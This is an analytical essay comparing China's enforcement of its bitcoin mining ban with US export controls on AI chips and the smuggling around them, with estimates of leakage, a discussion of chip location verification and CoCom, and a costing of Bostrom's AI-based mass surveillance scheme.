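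Officials then looked for mining inside legitimate organisations. *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* (Ouyang, 2021) reported that in November 2021 the planning agency said it would focus on industrial mining and state-owned organisations, and would consider punitive tariffs for miners who paid household electricity prices. *Despite ban, Bitcoin mining continues in China* (Morris, 2022) mentions checks on schools, hospitals and community centres, which receive subsidised power. In 2022 two Shanghai government commissions told every data centre operator in the city to inspect its sites and sign a pledge not to mine. Operators who broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on the city's public credit record.

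An electricity surcharge can be very effective against miners because their margins are thin. Early in 2026 a miner earned about $30 a day for each thousand terahashes per second, according to figures from the investment firm CoinShares cited by Frances in *Bitcoin News Today*. A fairly efficient machine uses 20 joules per terahash, so this much hashrate needs 20 kilowatts, or 480 kilowatt-hours a day. The miner therefore earns about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a surcharge of a few cents could wipe out the profit. But a surcharge affects only miners whose electricity supplier knows they are mining and is willing to impose it.

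### Finding the machines

Forkast's *China banned Bitcoin mining and became world's No.2 Bitcoin miner* reports that investigators looked for miners by checking for unusual electricity consumption and for internet connections to mining pools (groups of miners who combine their hashrate and share the rewards). Both methods use chokepoints that the Chinese state already controls.

Neither method is foolproof. A mining hall draws steady power around the clock, but so do cold stores, telephone exchanges and ordinary data centres. Some miners take their power directly from a generator or a small hydropower station, so the grid company can't measure their use. Others connect to a pool through proxy servers, which make their traffic appear to come from elsewhere.

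The authorities can also detect mining correctly but trace it to the wrong person. In November 2021, Peking University told its departments that the authorities had reported mining on some of its computers (Peking University, 2021). The university found that most of these machines had been infected with malware that mined for somebody else. It blamed weak passwords and careless downloads, and ordered a campus-wide security check.

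### From zero back to a fifth

The best-known estimates of where bitcoin is mined come from the University of Cambridge. Mining pools can see the internet address of every miner that connects to them, and several pools send Cambridge the share of their hashrate that appears to come from each country. The researchers assume that the rest of the network has the same distribution. The sample has covered only 32 to 38 percent of the network, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, and pools that began in China have supplied most of the data.

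Later figures come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by Luxor, an American company that trades mining machines and runs a mining pool. Hashrate Index bases its estimates on a weighted blend of pool data, machine sales and the use of certain mining software, according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*. Its estimate for late 2025 appears in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025), and its latest appears in Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026).

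| Date | China's share of world hashrate | Exahashes per second | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 46% | about 70 | Cambridge |
| July–August 2021 | about 0% | about 0 | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | about 40 | Cambridge |
| October 2025 | 14.1% | 145 | Hashrate Index |
| January 2026 | 11.7% | 125 | Hashrate Index |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 12.0% | 120 | Hashrate Index |
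| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | 115 | Hashrate Index |

The two series use different methods, so the fall from 21 to 14 percent may partly reflect that difference. Even with the smaller share, China's hashrate more than tripled over the same period because the whole network grew so much.

The zero in the summer of 2021 is almost certainly wrong. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) acknowledges that nobody could have found sites and power within a month for machines computing 30 exahashes per second. It suggests that many miners kept working through the summer but used foreign proxies, so the pools recorded them in other countries. By September they apparently felt safe enough to use Chinese proxies, which are faster; a miner who reports a solution late may lose the reward. The same data put 3 percent of the world's mining in Germany and 2 percent in Ireland,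 though Cambridge knows of no significant mines in either country.

Even so, the shutdown was large. The network's total hashrate is much harder to disguise than its location, because anyone can estimate it from how quickly miners find solutions. It fell to 57 exahashes per second on 27 June 2021 and did not return to roughly its earlier level until December. Many Chinese miners had switched off, and many of those moved abroad. Kazakhstan's share of the hashrate reached 18 percent in August, and its power grid soon suffered repeated outages.

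### How much electricity

How much electricity China's bitcoin miners use depends on the efficiency of their machines. Nobody has published a reliable average for China, but in the second quarter of 2026 Philpot described modern machines as using 14 to 17 joules per terahash and those using 25 or more as unprofitable. Assuming 20 joules per terahash, a reasonable figure for a mixed fleet, China's 145 exahashes (145 million terahashes) per second would need 2.9 gigawatts. A range of 15 to 25 joules gives 2.2 to 3.6 gigawatts. These estimates exclude cooling.

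China's hidden miners were using 2.9 gigawatts. Over a year, that comes to about 25 terawatt-hours, roughly a quarter of one percent of China's electricity. Frances mentions a lease of 245 megawatts for AI computing at a single American site, reportedly worth $7 billion over 15 years. The miners were using about twelve times as much power, though companies are building AI sites several times larger than that one.

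Judged by its stated purpose, the ban looks more successful than it does by hashrate. The whole bitcoin network used an estimated 89 terawatt-hours in 2021, an average of about 10 gigawatts, so China's 46 percent share before the ban would have been 4.7 gigawatts. On these rough figures, China had twice as much hashrate in October 2025 as before the ban but used about 40 percent less electricity for it, mainly because the machines had improved. If China had kept 46 percent of the much larger network, its miners would have needed about 9.5 gigawatts. They used about 30 percent of that, which would be the leakage. The true figure may be higher, because China's share had been falling since 2019 and might have kept falling without a ban.

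Cambridge cites research suggesting that the ban worsened bitcoin's worldwide environmental footprint. Some of the miners who left China had been using Sichuan's hydropower and ended up on grids that rely more on coal and gas.

### Xinjiang in December 2025

TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) reported in October that several people in the mining-machine trade said large batches of equipment were going to Xinjiang, a huge, thinly populated region rich in energy. Inspections there in December produced the best evidence so far of what the hidden industry looks like, although the first reports exaggerated its losses.

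Jack Kong, a former co-chair of the machine maker Canaan, wrote that the network had lost about 100 exahashes per second in a day and that at least 400,000 machines had shut down in China. Harper (2025), in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*, estimated that the machines had used 1.3 to 1.63 gigawatts, assuming the typical machine was an Antminer S19, a 2020 model. These figures are inconsistent, because an S19 computes about 95 terahashes per second, so 400,000 of them would produce only 38 exahashes per second. To reach 100, each machine would have to be as fast as the newest and most expensive models.

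Individual pools' records suggest a much smaller loss. According to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025), the steepest drops came from pools that mainly serve North America, where a cold snap had led miners to cut their power use. Most pools with Chinese origins recovered within days. Only SpiderPool stayed well below its earlier level, by about 20 exahashes per second. Philpot likewise lowered the estimate for China by 20 exahashes per second in January 2026. The two figures are only partly independent, since Hashrate Index also uses pool data.

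Some operators may have switched off until the inspectors had gone, as TheEnergyMag suggests, so the quick recovery does not prove that the inspections missed most mines. Unlike the Iraqis, who had to move their magnets, a miner can stop the most visible sign of his activity without moving anything.

Philpot attributes the further decline in 2026 to continuing enforcement in Xinjiang, but the fall in bitcoin's price can explain it just as well. Bitcoin had lost about half its value since October 2025, and miners worldwide were switching off older machines. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, the whole network shrank by 12 percent, while China's part of it shrank by only 8 percent.

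### Why mining came back

Concealment explains some of the return. Cambridge points to small, scattered sites and electricity from outside the grid. A shed with ten machines uses no more power than a small workshop, but using 2.9 gigawatts would take more than 80,000 such sheds. Even if the average site used a megawatt, there would be 2,900 of them, each with its own transformer, cooling fans and deliveries. It is hard to believe that county officials and power companies missed most of them.

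Local toleration is a better explanation for the large sites. Xinjiang produces more wind, solar and coal power than it can easily send to the cities in the east, so a miner may be buying electricity that a generator could not otherwise sell. Press reports in 2025 described local governments that had built too many data centres and wanted tenants. The strongest evidence comes from Harper's sources, who traced the December inspections to operators who had advertised their sites on Chinese social media. Operators who did this were probably not hiding their mines from the county government. TheEnergyMag concludes that officials had tolerated mining in remote areas as long as the operators kept a low profile, and Harper says that people close to the Communist Party received special treatment.

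As early as March 2022, the central government's anti-corruption agency warned that some public servants were using state resources to mine. In August 2023 a court sentenced Xiao Yi, a former party chief of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for bribery and for abusing his office to help a mining company. Chinese media reported that he had told officials to disguise the company's electricity use in their statistics. Such misreporting is a serious weakness in any system that relies on power data, because the officials who compile the data may be protecting the miner.

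Sales of new machines suggest that the recovery is more than an error in the location data. Canaan, a Chinese maker of mining machines listed in New York, earned 2.8 percent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 percent in 2024, according to company filings that Reuters cited in November 2025. Some Chinese buyers may have sent their machines abroad, and Canaan is smaller than its main rival, Bitmain. Still, such a large increase would be odd if mining in China had been dying out. It is unclear from the sales whether the buyers were hiding from local officials or working with them.

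There is less evidence that the central government has softened its policy. In February 2026 the central bank and other agencies replaced the 2021 notice on trading in virtual currencies. *中国境内虚拟货币监管新规 42 号文的解读与思考* (廖 and 夏 2026), a commentary by two lawyers, finds that the new notice keeps most of the old rules, including orders to close existing mines and prohibit new ones. One of Harper's sources also said that the central government had initiated the Xinjiang inspections. Beijing may have given mining less attention once it no longer threatened energy targets or the currency, but this would be hard to distinguish from weak enforcement of a policy that was still a high priority.

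### What carries over to AI

AI data centres resemble bitcoin mines in ways that help the police find them. Both contain thousands of specialised machines that use a lot of power and give off nearly all of it as heat. The two industries also share some sites, and listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion of contracts to provide AI computing. If a local government can overlook mines that together use hundreds of megawatts, it could presumably overlook an AI data centre too, especially one that paid better.

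Bitcoin mining is nevertheless much easier to scatter than AI training. Each mining machine makes its guesses independently, so 10,000 machines spread over 1,000 sheds earn about as much as 10,000 in one hall, and an ordinary internet connection is enough for each shed. The machines that train a large AI model have to exchange huge amounts of data as they work, so companies usually put them close together, although researchers are working on ways to spread training over many sites.

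Miners can also tolerate interruptions, since switching off for a week's inspection loses them only a week's income. Frances notes that AI work needs almost continuous power, and that an AI site costs about $8 million to $15 million per megawatt to build, compared with $700,000 to $1 million for a mine. A hidden 100-megawatt AI site would cost around $1 billion and would be expensive to leave idle whenever inspectors came. But penalty tariffs of a few extra cents per kilowatt-hour, which threaten a miner's profit, would do little to deter an AI developer who had spent that much.

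China also made little use of one of its strongest chokepoints, the supply of mining machines. A few Chinese companies, led by Bitmain, design most of the world's machines, and the government could have stopped them from selling at home as soon as it banned mining. Canaan, one of these companies, reported growing domestic sales in its public accounts, which suggests that the authorities did not treat selling the machines as an offence. For several years, manufacturers kept supplying new equipment while local officials were supposed to find and close mines.

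## Export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, so that it would not have to search for the chips there. This focus on sales differs from China's approach to mining machines.

Through export controls, the United States, a democracy, is trying to control foreign buyers rather than its own people. American officials cannot search a data centre in Shenzhen or recruit its staff as informers, and a Chinese dealer who resells a smuggled chip breaks no Chinese law. The controls are therefore poor evidence about domestic surveillance, but they are the largest test so far of whether a government can keep track of computing hardware after it leaves the factory.

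### Who makes the chips

An AI chip does many simple calculations at once, and training a model consists mostly of such calculations. Researchers measure stocks of these chips in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of an H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022, and newer chips count for more than one unit.

Very few companies design AI chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* describes a sales database that covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei. Before the controls, Nvidia alone had about 90 percent of the Chinese market, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Manufacturing is even more concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading chips sold outside China, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory that goes with them. A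 single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The United States and some of its allies also restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, which makes it hard for Huawei to replace the chips Nvidia cannot sell there.

Nobody can make an H100 in a workshop, so the factories are a chokepoint. Chips are harder to control once they leave the factory, because server makers, cloud companies, brokers and freight forwarders all handle them. Controls can also fail at the factory itself. Galeev and Sastry write in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that TSMC may have made millions of restricted chips for Huawei.

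### Four years of changing rules

The US rules of October 2022 set performance thresholds, and Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just below them. A year later the Commerce Department extended the rules to more chips. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a licence for these chips wherever they operate, according to guidance from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), which runs the controls.

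In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the system. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* explains that companies in countries such as Singapore could therefore keep buying chips without a licence, and Chinese companies could rent time on those chips.

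US rules on chip exports to China changed repeatedly in 2025. In April the United States began to require a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited imports of the chip. In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

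In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the rules for selling some AI chips to China. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such sales. They now judge each application separately if the chip's memory is not too fast and its "total processing performance" is below 21,000. Total processing performance is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The H200 scores about 16,000. The seller must show that the exports will not delay American orders, and it may ship no more than half as many units to China as to American customers. An independent American laboratory tests a sample of the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.

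Most of these conditions protect American supply. Officials largely depend on the buyer's own reports to know what happens to a chip inside China. The 25 percent fee also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales, so in this version of the enforcer problem the state itself has the conflicting interest.

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) made the licensing records public. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments* lists 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. Few of the chips seem to have arrived. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, a Commerce official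 told the committee in July that very few had shipped, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

The current rules took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. They also need one to supply any data centre that they know will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence. Before the rules took effect, renting chips abroad was generally a lawful alternative to smuggling them.

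### The smuggling cases

American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations, according to a government statement quoted in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The table gives the latest reported status of the main American cases and one from Taiwan. Everything in it except the guilty pleas is an allegation.

| Case | Amount | Latest reported status |
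|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | At least $160 million | A company and its owner have pleaded guilty |
| Super Micro, California | $2.5 billion ordered, at least $510 million diverted | One guilty plea, one denial, one fugitive |
| Taiwan | 130 servers | Nine people charged, August 2026 |
| Earthmade, California | More than $300 million | Owner arrested, October 2026 |
| Megaspeed, Singapore | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Criminal investigation, no charges announced |

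The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper on 8 December 2025. The Wire China points out that Trump approved H200 sales on the same day. The smugglers had dealt in H200s as well as H100s, so the government was prosecuting people for exporting a chip whose sale it had just approved.

The Super Micro case is the largest. Prosecutors say that a co-founder of the server maker and a sales manager had a company in Southeast Asia order servers that were really for China. AP reported in March 2026 that servers worth at least $510 million had allegedly gone to China after being assembled in the United States. In October a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts. The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports the allegation that he helped set up dummy servers for a Commerce Department inspector when the real ones were already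 in China.

The co-founder denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), and his trial has reportedly moved to March 2027. Super Micro is not a defendant. According to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*, the company said in August that an independent review had found that its current senior managers did not know of the alleged scheme.

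Prosecutors in Taiwan call a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure" in illegal sales of servers containing the B300, one of Nvidia's best chips (*Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China*, China Economic Review, 2026, citing the Financial Times). The owner of Earthmade, a small computer company near Los Angeles, allegedly told manufacturers that his servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore. *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (Los Angeles Times) describes one order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million, which the company shipped to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged accomplice later told a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

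Megaspeed, a cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed says it obeys all laws, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but didn't put it on a trade blacklist until November 2026. Prosecutors have since subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness.

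Several of these cases involve employees of the companies that are supposed to enforce the rules. The government relies on chipmakers and server makers to check their customers, but the sales staff at these companies sell more when they ask fewer questions. North Korea's border guards have a similar conflict of interest.

### How many chips got through

The most thorough public estimate of AI chip smuggling is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing. The group estimated the quantity from both ends of the smuggling route.

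One study of chip smuggling started from the export side, listing every allegation of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025. These came to roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents. The study reduced this number to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then increased it to allow for smuggling that nobody had noticed. Because the sizes of both corrections were unknown, it drew values for them at random from plausible ranges many times. The median result was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

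At the Chinese end, the paper multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sold. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who did not use dealers. This gave a median of about 700,000 chips. Combining the two methods gave 660,000.

Epoch AI compared its result with two earlier estimates. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had studied 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had extended their figures to 2025. In H100-equivalents:

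| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total to end of 2025 | 90% range for total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | from CNAS | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The agreement among these estimates is less impressive than it seems because they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about dealers largely from CNAS. Epoch AI's export-side estimate, which it weighted more heavily, is more independent because it draws on indictments as well as press reports.

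Customs records are more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Importers had little reason to hide the servers from Chinese customs, which may explain why China's figures include trade that is absent from Malaysia's. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap may be ordinary misreporting, but this route could still account for more than a quarter of the median estimate.

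Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. Smuggled chips therefore made up about a third of China's total. The 90 percent range for smuggling implies a share between about a fifth and well over half. These amounts are small relative to the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts China's share of global AI computing power at just over 5 percent without smuggled chips, and smuggling raises it to perhaps 8 percent.

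Any estimate of the leakage depends on a guess about how much China would have bought without the controls. Nvidia used to earn a fifth or more of its data-centre revenue there. If China would otherwise have owned a fifth of the world's AI computing power, it would have had about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, or 3.2 million more than it obtained legally. Smuggling filled about 20 percent of this gap, with a range of roughly 10 to 50 percent. This is not far from the 30 percent leakage from China's ban on bitcoin mining, although both figures are rough.

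BIS says its aim is to maintain American technological superiority. By that standard the controls have probably been sufficient so far, because they left China with a much smaller share of the world's computing power than it would have bought without them. They would not be enough if the aim were to stop China from training any particular model, since 660,000 H100-equivalents is about what the American developer xAI had at the time. However, xAI can use its chips together in a few large sites, while many of the smuggled chips went to separate buyers in lots of a few hundred.

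Smuggling has also kept up with the market. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled from 2024 to 2025, while the computing power of newly sold chips worldwide grew about 2.5 times a year. A stock of chips soon matters less in a market growing this fast, so smugglers have to keep increasing their shipments to have the same effect.

### Why prosecutions cannot measure leakage

Court cases cannot simply be added up to measure chip smuggling, because the share of smuggling that gets detected is uncertain. Suppose that investigators and journalists have correctly identified 200,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. If they find 80 percent of all smuggling, the true total is 250,000. If they find 10 percent, it is 2 million. Epoch AI considered detection rates across this range and could not confidently choose one. Its central guess of 25 percent draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud,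 which may not apply to chip smuggling.

The known cases also vary widely in size. Super Micro and Megaspeed make up almost 90 percent of the computing power on Epoch AI's list, and no court has yet established how much either one sent to China. The Super Micro figure assumes that most of the $2.5 billion in orders could have been diverted, while prosecutors have specified only $510 million. If both cases turned out to be much smaller than alleged, the list's total would shrink to a fraction of its present size, even though the number of chips in China would be the same.

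Cases also come to light late. Prosecutors say Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in 2024, but it was not on the list Epoch AI published in April 2026. A rise in prosecutions may result from more smuggling, more investigators or the end of some long inquiries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its chips unless sellers and cloud companies have to identify their customers.

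### A small agency

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) polices exports of every kind, including machine tools and aircraft parts, with fewer than 600 employees. Congress raised its budget from about $191 million in 2025 to about $235 million for 2026. The orders in the Super Micro case alone were worth more than ten times the 2026 budget. For years a single BIS officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, the region through which most of the alleged smuggling passed.

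Such an agency can examine licence applications, but chips leave the factories in the millions, too many for it to inspect. Sales records do not reliably show where the chips are. Nvidia attributed 22 percent of its revenue to Singapore, but only 1 percent of its chips were in use there, according to 2025 figures in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Singapore's prime minister says most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird have proposed a registry of chips and their owners because, they write, "BIS does not know where exported AI chips are".

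### Checking a chip's location

A registry relies on owners to tell the truth, so some researchers want chips whose location can be checked remotely. A trusted computer would send the chip a random number. The chip would sign the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and send it back, and the computer would measure how long this took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so in five milliseconds a signal can make a round trip to a chip at most about 500 kilometres away. If the reply arrives within that time, the chip must be within that distance of the computer.

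Kuala Lumpur is nearly 1,900 kilometres from the closest part of China, so a signal takes at least 19 milliseconds to make the round trip by fibre. A computer in Kuala Lumpur could thus confirm from a quick reply that a chip was still in the region, without learning its exact address. A smuggler could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but to make it seem closer he would have to extract its key, which good hardware design can make difficult but probably not impossible.

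A missing reply is harder to interpret, because chips can also fail, sit in storage or run in secure data centres with no outside connection. If 1 percent of five million chips stopped replying each year for innocent reasons, inspectors would have 50,000 to look for, as many as are missing at Megaspeed. Most would be in a few large sites, so one visit could account for thousands, but inspectors would still need staff and permission to enter. Location checks also do nothing about chips already in China, or about Chinese companies that rent chips elsewhere.

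The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. The White House recommended exploring such checks that July, and in December Nvidia said it had developed optional software that lets customers track their chips. Optional tracking helps honest owners find stolen equipment, but a smuggler would leave it off. The H200 conditions of January 2026 and the main changes of that November did not include location checks.

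Nvidia has opposed building remote "kill switches" into its chips, and in July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the company over suspicions that the H20 could be tracked or disabled. Chinese companies that expect Nvidia's chips to be used to monitor them have another reason to buy from Huawei. This incentive matters more for chips the United States wants to sell to China than for chips it wants to keep out of China.

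### CoCom

Western governments ran a similar system during the Cold War, and people complained about it constantly. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began in 1949 and lasted 45 years. Its members, eventually 17 countries, agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. The early lists even included typewriters. No treaty bound the members, and only the United States controlled its goods after they reached the first foreign buyer.

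Soviet agents and their suppliers got around CoCom's export controls for decades, usually by sending goods through third countries. Galeev and Sastry list mainframes, industrial computers and supercomputers that reached the Soviet Union this way, including machines that helped its missile designers. In 1983 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained that America's allies were not effectively controlling re-exports.

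Only one case led to severe punishment. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state arms maker Kongsberg supplied computer-controlled machine tools that helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines. Norway's trade ministry had recorded the equipment as spare parts for a civilian plant, and Japan's ministry had recorded it as older models not on the control lists. The United States sanctioned both suppliers. Galeev and Sastry think it reacted so strongly partly because it was worried about competition from Japan's technology companies.

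They nevertheless conclude that CoCom essentially worked, though they call its results mixed. The best argument for their view is that smuggling gave the Soviet Union individual machines but not a computer industry. In the late 1960s, Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. Soviet-bloc factories began delivering the copies in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. Smuggled machines were also scarce and badly distributed. A truck factory, several military plants, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic committee all tried to get the same IBM computer, sometimes bidding against each other.

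Much of this waste came from central planning, so it is hard to say how much of the Soviet lag was due to CoCom. Even with free access to Western computers, the Soviet Union might have used them poorly. The controls probably delayed it by some years in fields that needed whole installations with spare parts and maintenance, and by much less where one machine or design was enough.

China is better placed to withstand export controls than the Soviet Union was. It has large technology companies with customers abroad, it has recruited engineers from TSMC and ASML, and it can threaten to withhold rare earth minerals that foreign chipmakers need. American controls also have less support from allies than the Cold War CoCom controls had. Eric Hirschhorn, a former head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, compared controls by one country to "damming half the river". But the Soviet Union could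 buy computers from manufacturers in many countries, whereas TSMC still makes almost every advanced AI chip produced outside China.

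## Could AI make monitoring everyone affordable?

In most of the cases so far, the state had too few people to do the monitoring. The Stasi had only enough staff to watch about one East German in 700 around the clock, and the agency that runs America's chip controls has fewer than 600 employees. If software can now do much of that work, these cases may be a poor guide to what a surveillance state could achieve.

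Software has greatly reduced the labor needed to monitor what people say. If a person says 18,000 words a day, reading them would take about 72 minutes. At that rate, the Stasi would have needed 2.4 million people reading eight hours a day, every day of the year, to read everything that 16 million East Germans said. A language model could read the same words for about $70 million a year, at the price worked out below.

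### Bostrom's urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gives the best-known reason a government might want to watch everyone. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

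In his main example, anyone could set off a nuclear bomb with common household objects, whereas real bombs need material that is very hard to make. Governments could not confiscate all the ingredients, and physicists would keep rediscovering the method. Sooner or later some people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and the world cannot reliably solve problems that need global cooperation. People's motives also vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means that at least 15 percent of the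 world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. He doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident it is false.

Bostrom considers milder remedies and finds that none works in general. Secrets get out, and threats don't deter people who are willing to die. Even halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows whether a catastrophe would require one such person or thousands. He concludes that a general defence would need extremely effective policing within states and strong global governance.

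Even on Bostrom's argument, only some black balls require total control. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty, which is at least 8,300 people in today's world. If any one of them could kill everybody, the police would need about a 99.992 percent chance of stopping each person to have even odds of stopping them all. If each could destroy only one city and the police stopped 99 percent of them, 83 cities would be lost, but civilisation would probably survive.

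Watching citizens also does little to prevent dangers that come from governments. Bostrom mentions a race to build superintelligent AI, in which a leading developer might launch an unsafe system because a rival would otherwise launch one first. A state that knew everything its citizens did could still join that race.

### The freedom tag

Bostrom calls his monitoring scheme the "High-tech Panopticon", after an eighteenth-century prison design that let one guard see into every cell. Everyone wears a device around the neck with the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". The tag's cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to a data centre, where AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects.

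If something looks suspicious, the software passes the recording to a "freedom officer" in a 24-hour monitoring station. The officer can question the wearer through the tag, or send a drone or the police. People may take off the tag only where other sensors cover them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide names and faces until an investigator needs them. Software and people monitor the officers for abuse.

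He also describes partial versions, in which a government might make only "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags, or build the whole system and leave it mostly unused until a dangerous discovery appears. He doubts that a government could safely wait to start building, because the work would take years and there might be only hours or days of warning.

Bostrom warns that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. He reaches no verdict in his paper on whether the benefits outweigh these dangers, and he told the student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". A reader of a critical essay, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, made a similar correction, and the essay's author agreed that Bostrom argues only "pro tanto". This means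 that the risk of a black ball counts in favour of surveillance, but other considerations may outweigh it.

### The price of watching one person

Bostrom writes that if the cost of monitoring fell to about $140 per person a year, the world could monitor everyone for less than 1 percent of its output. He offers this figure as an illustration and does not estimate the system's actual cost.

Speech would be cheap for AI to monitor. Language models process text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Someone who says 18,000 words a day produces 24,000 tokens, or about 8.8 million a year. At $0.50 per million tokens, processing them costs about $4.40. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it charged $1.25 per million input tokens for the full model and $0.05 for the smallest version, which would put the yearly cost between about $0.44 and $11.

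The other parts of the system are harder to price. The table uses round assumptions for a fairly rich country, with a tag that records for 16 hours a day:

| Item | Assumption | Dollars per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reading speech | 24,000 tokens a day at $0.50 per million | 4 |
| Transcribing speech | 2 hours a day at 4 cents an hour | 29 |
| Analysing video | One image every 10 seconds, 250 tokens each | 263 |
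| The tag | $100, replaced every three years | 33 |
| Sending the data | 7.2 gigabytes a day at 2 cents each | 53 |
| Storage | 30 days of recordings at $20 per terabyte a year | 4 |
| Human review | One false alarm a month, 10 minutes each, at $20 an hour | 40 |
| Police visits | 1% of alarms, four officer-hours each, at $20 an hour | 10 |
| Total | | 436 |

The total is about three times Bostrom's figure. For 8.3 billion people, it comes to $3.6 trillion a year, or roughly 3 percent of world output. A rich state could afford this, but a country that produces $1,000 per person could not, even with much lower wages.

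Analysing video accounts for 60 percent of the cost, even at only six images a minute. At one image a second, the total would rise to about $2,800. But a simple program in the tag could discard most images before they reached a larger model, which might cut the cost of video by far more than half.

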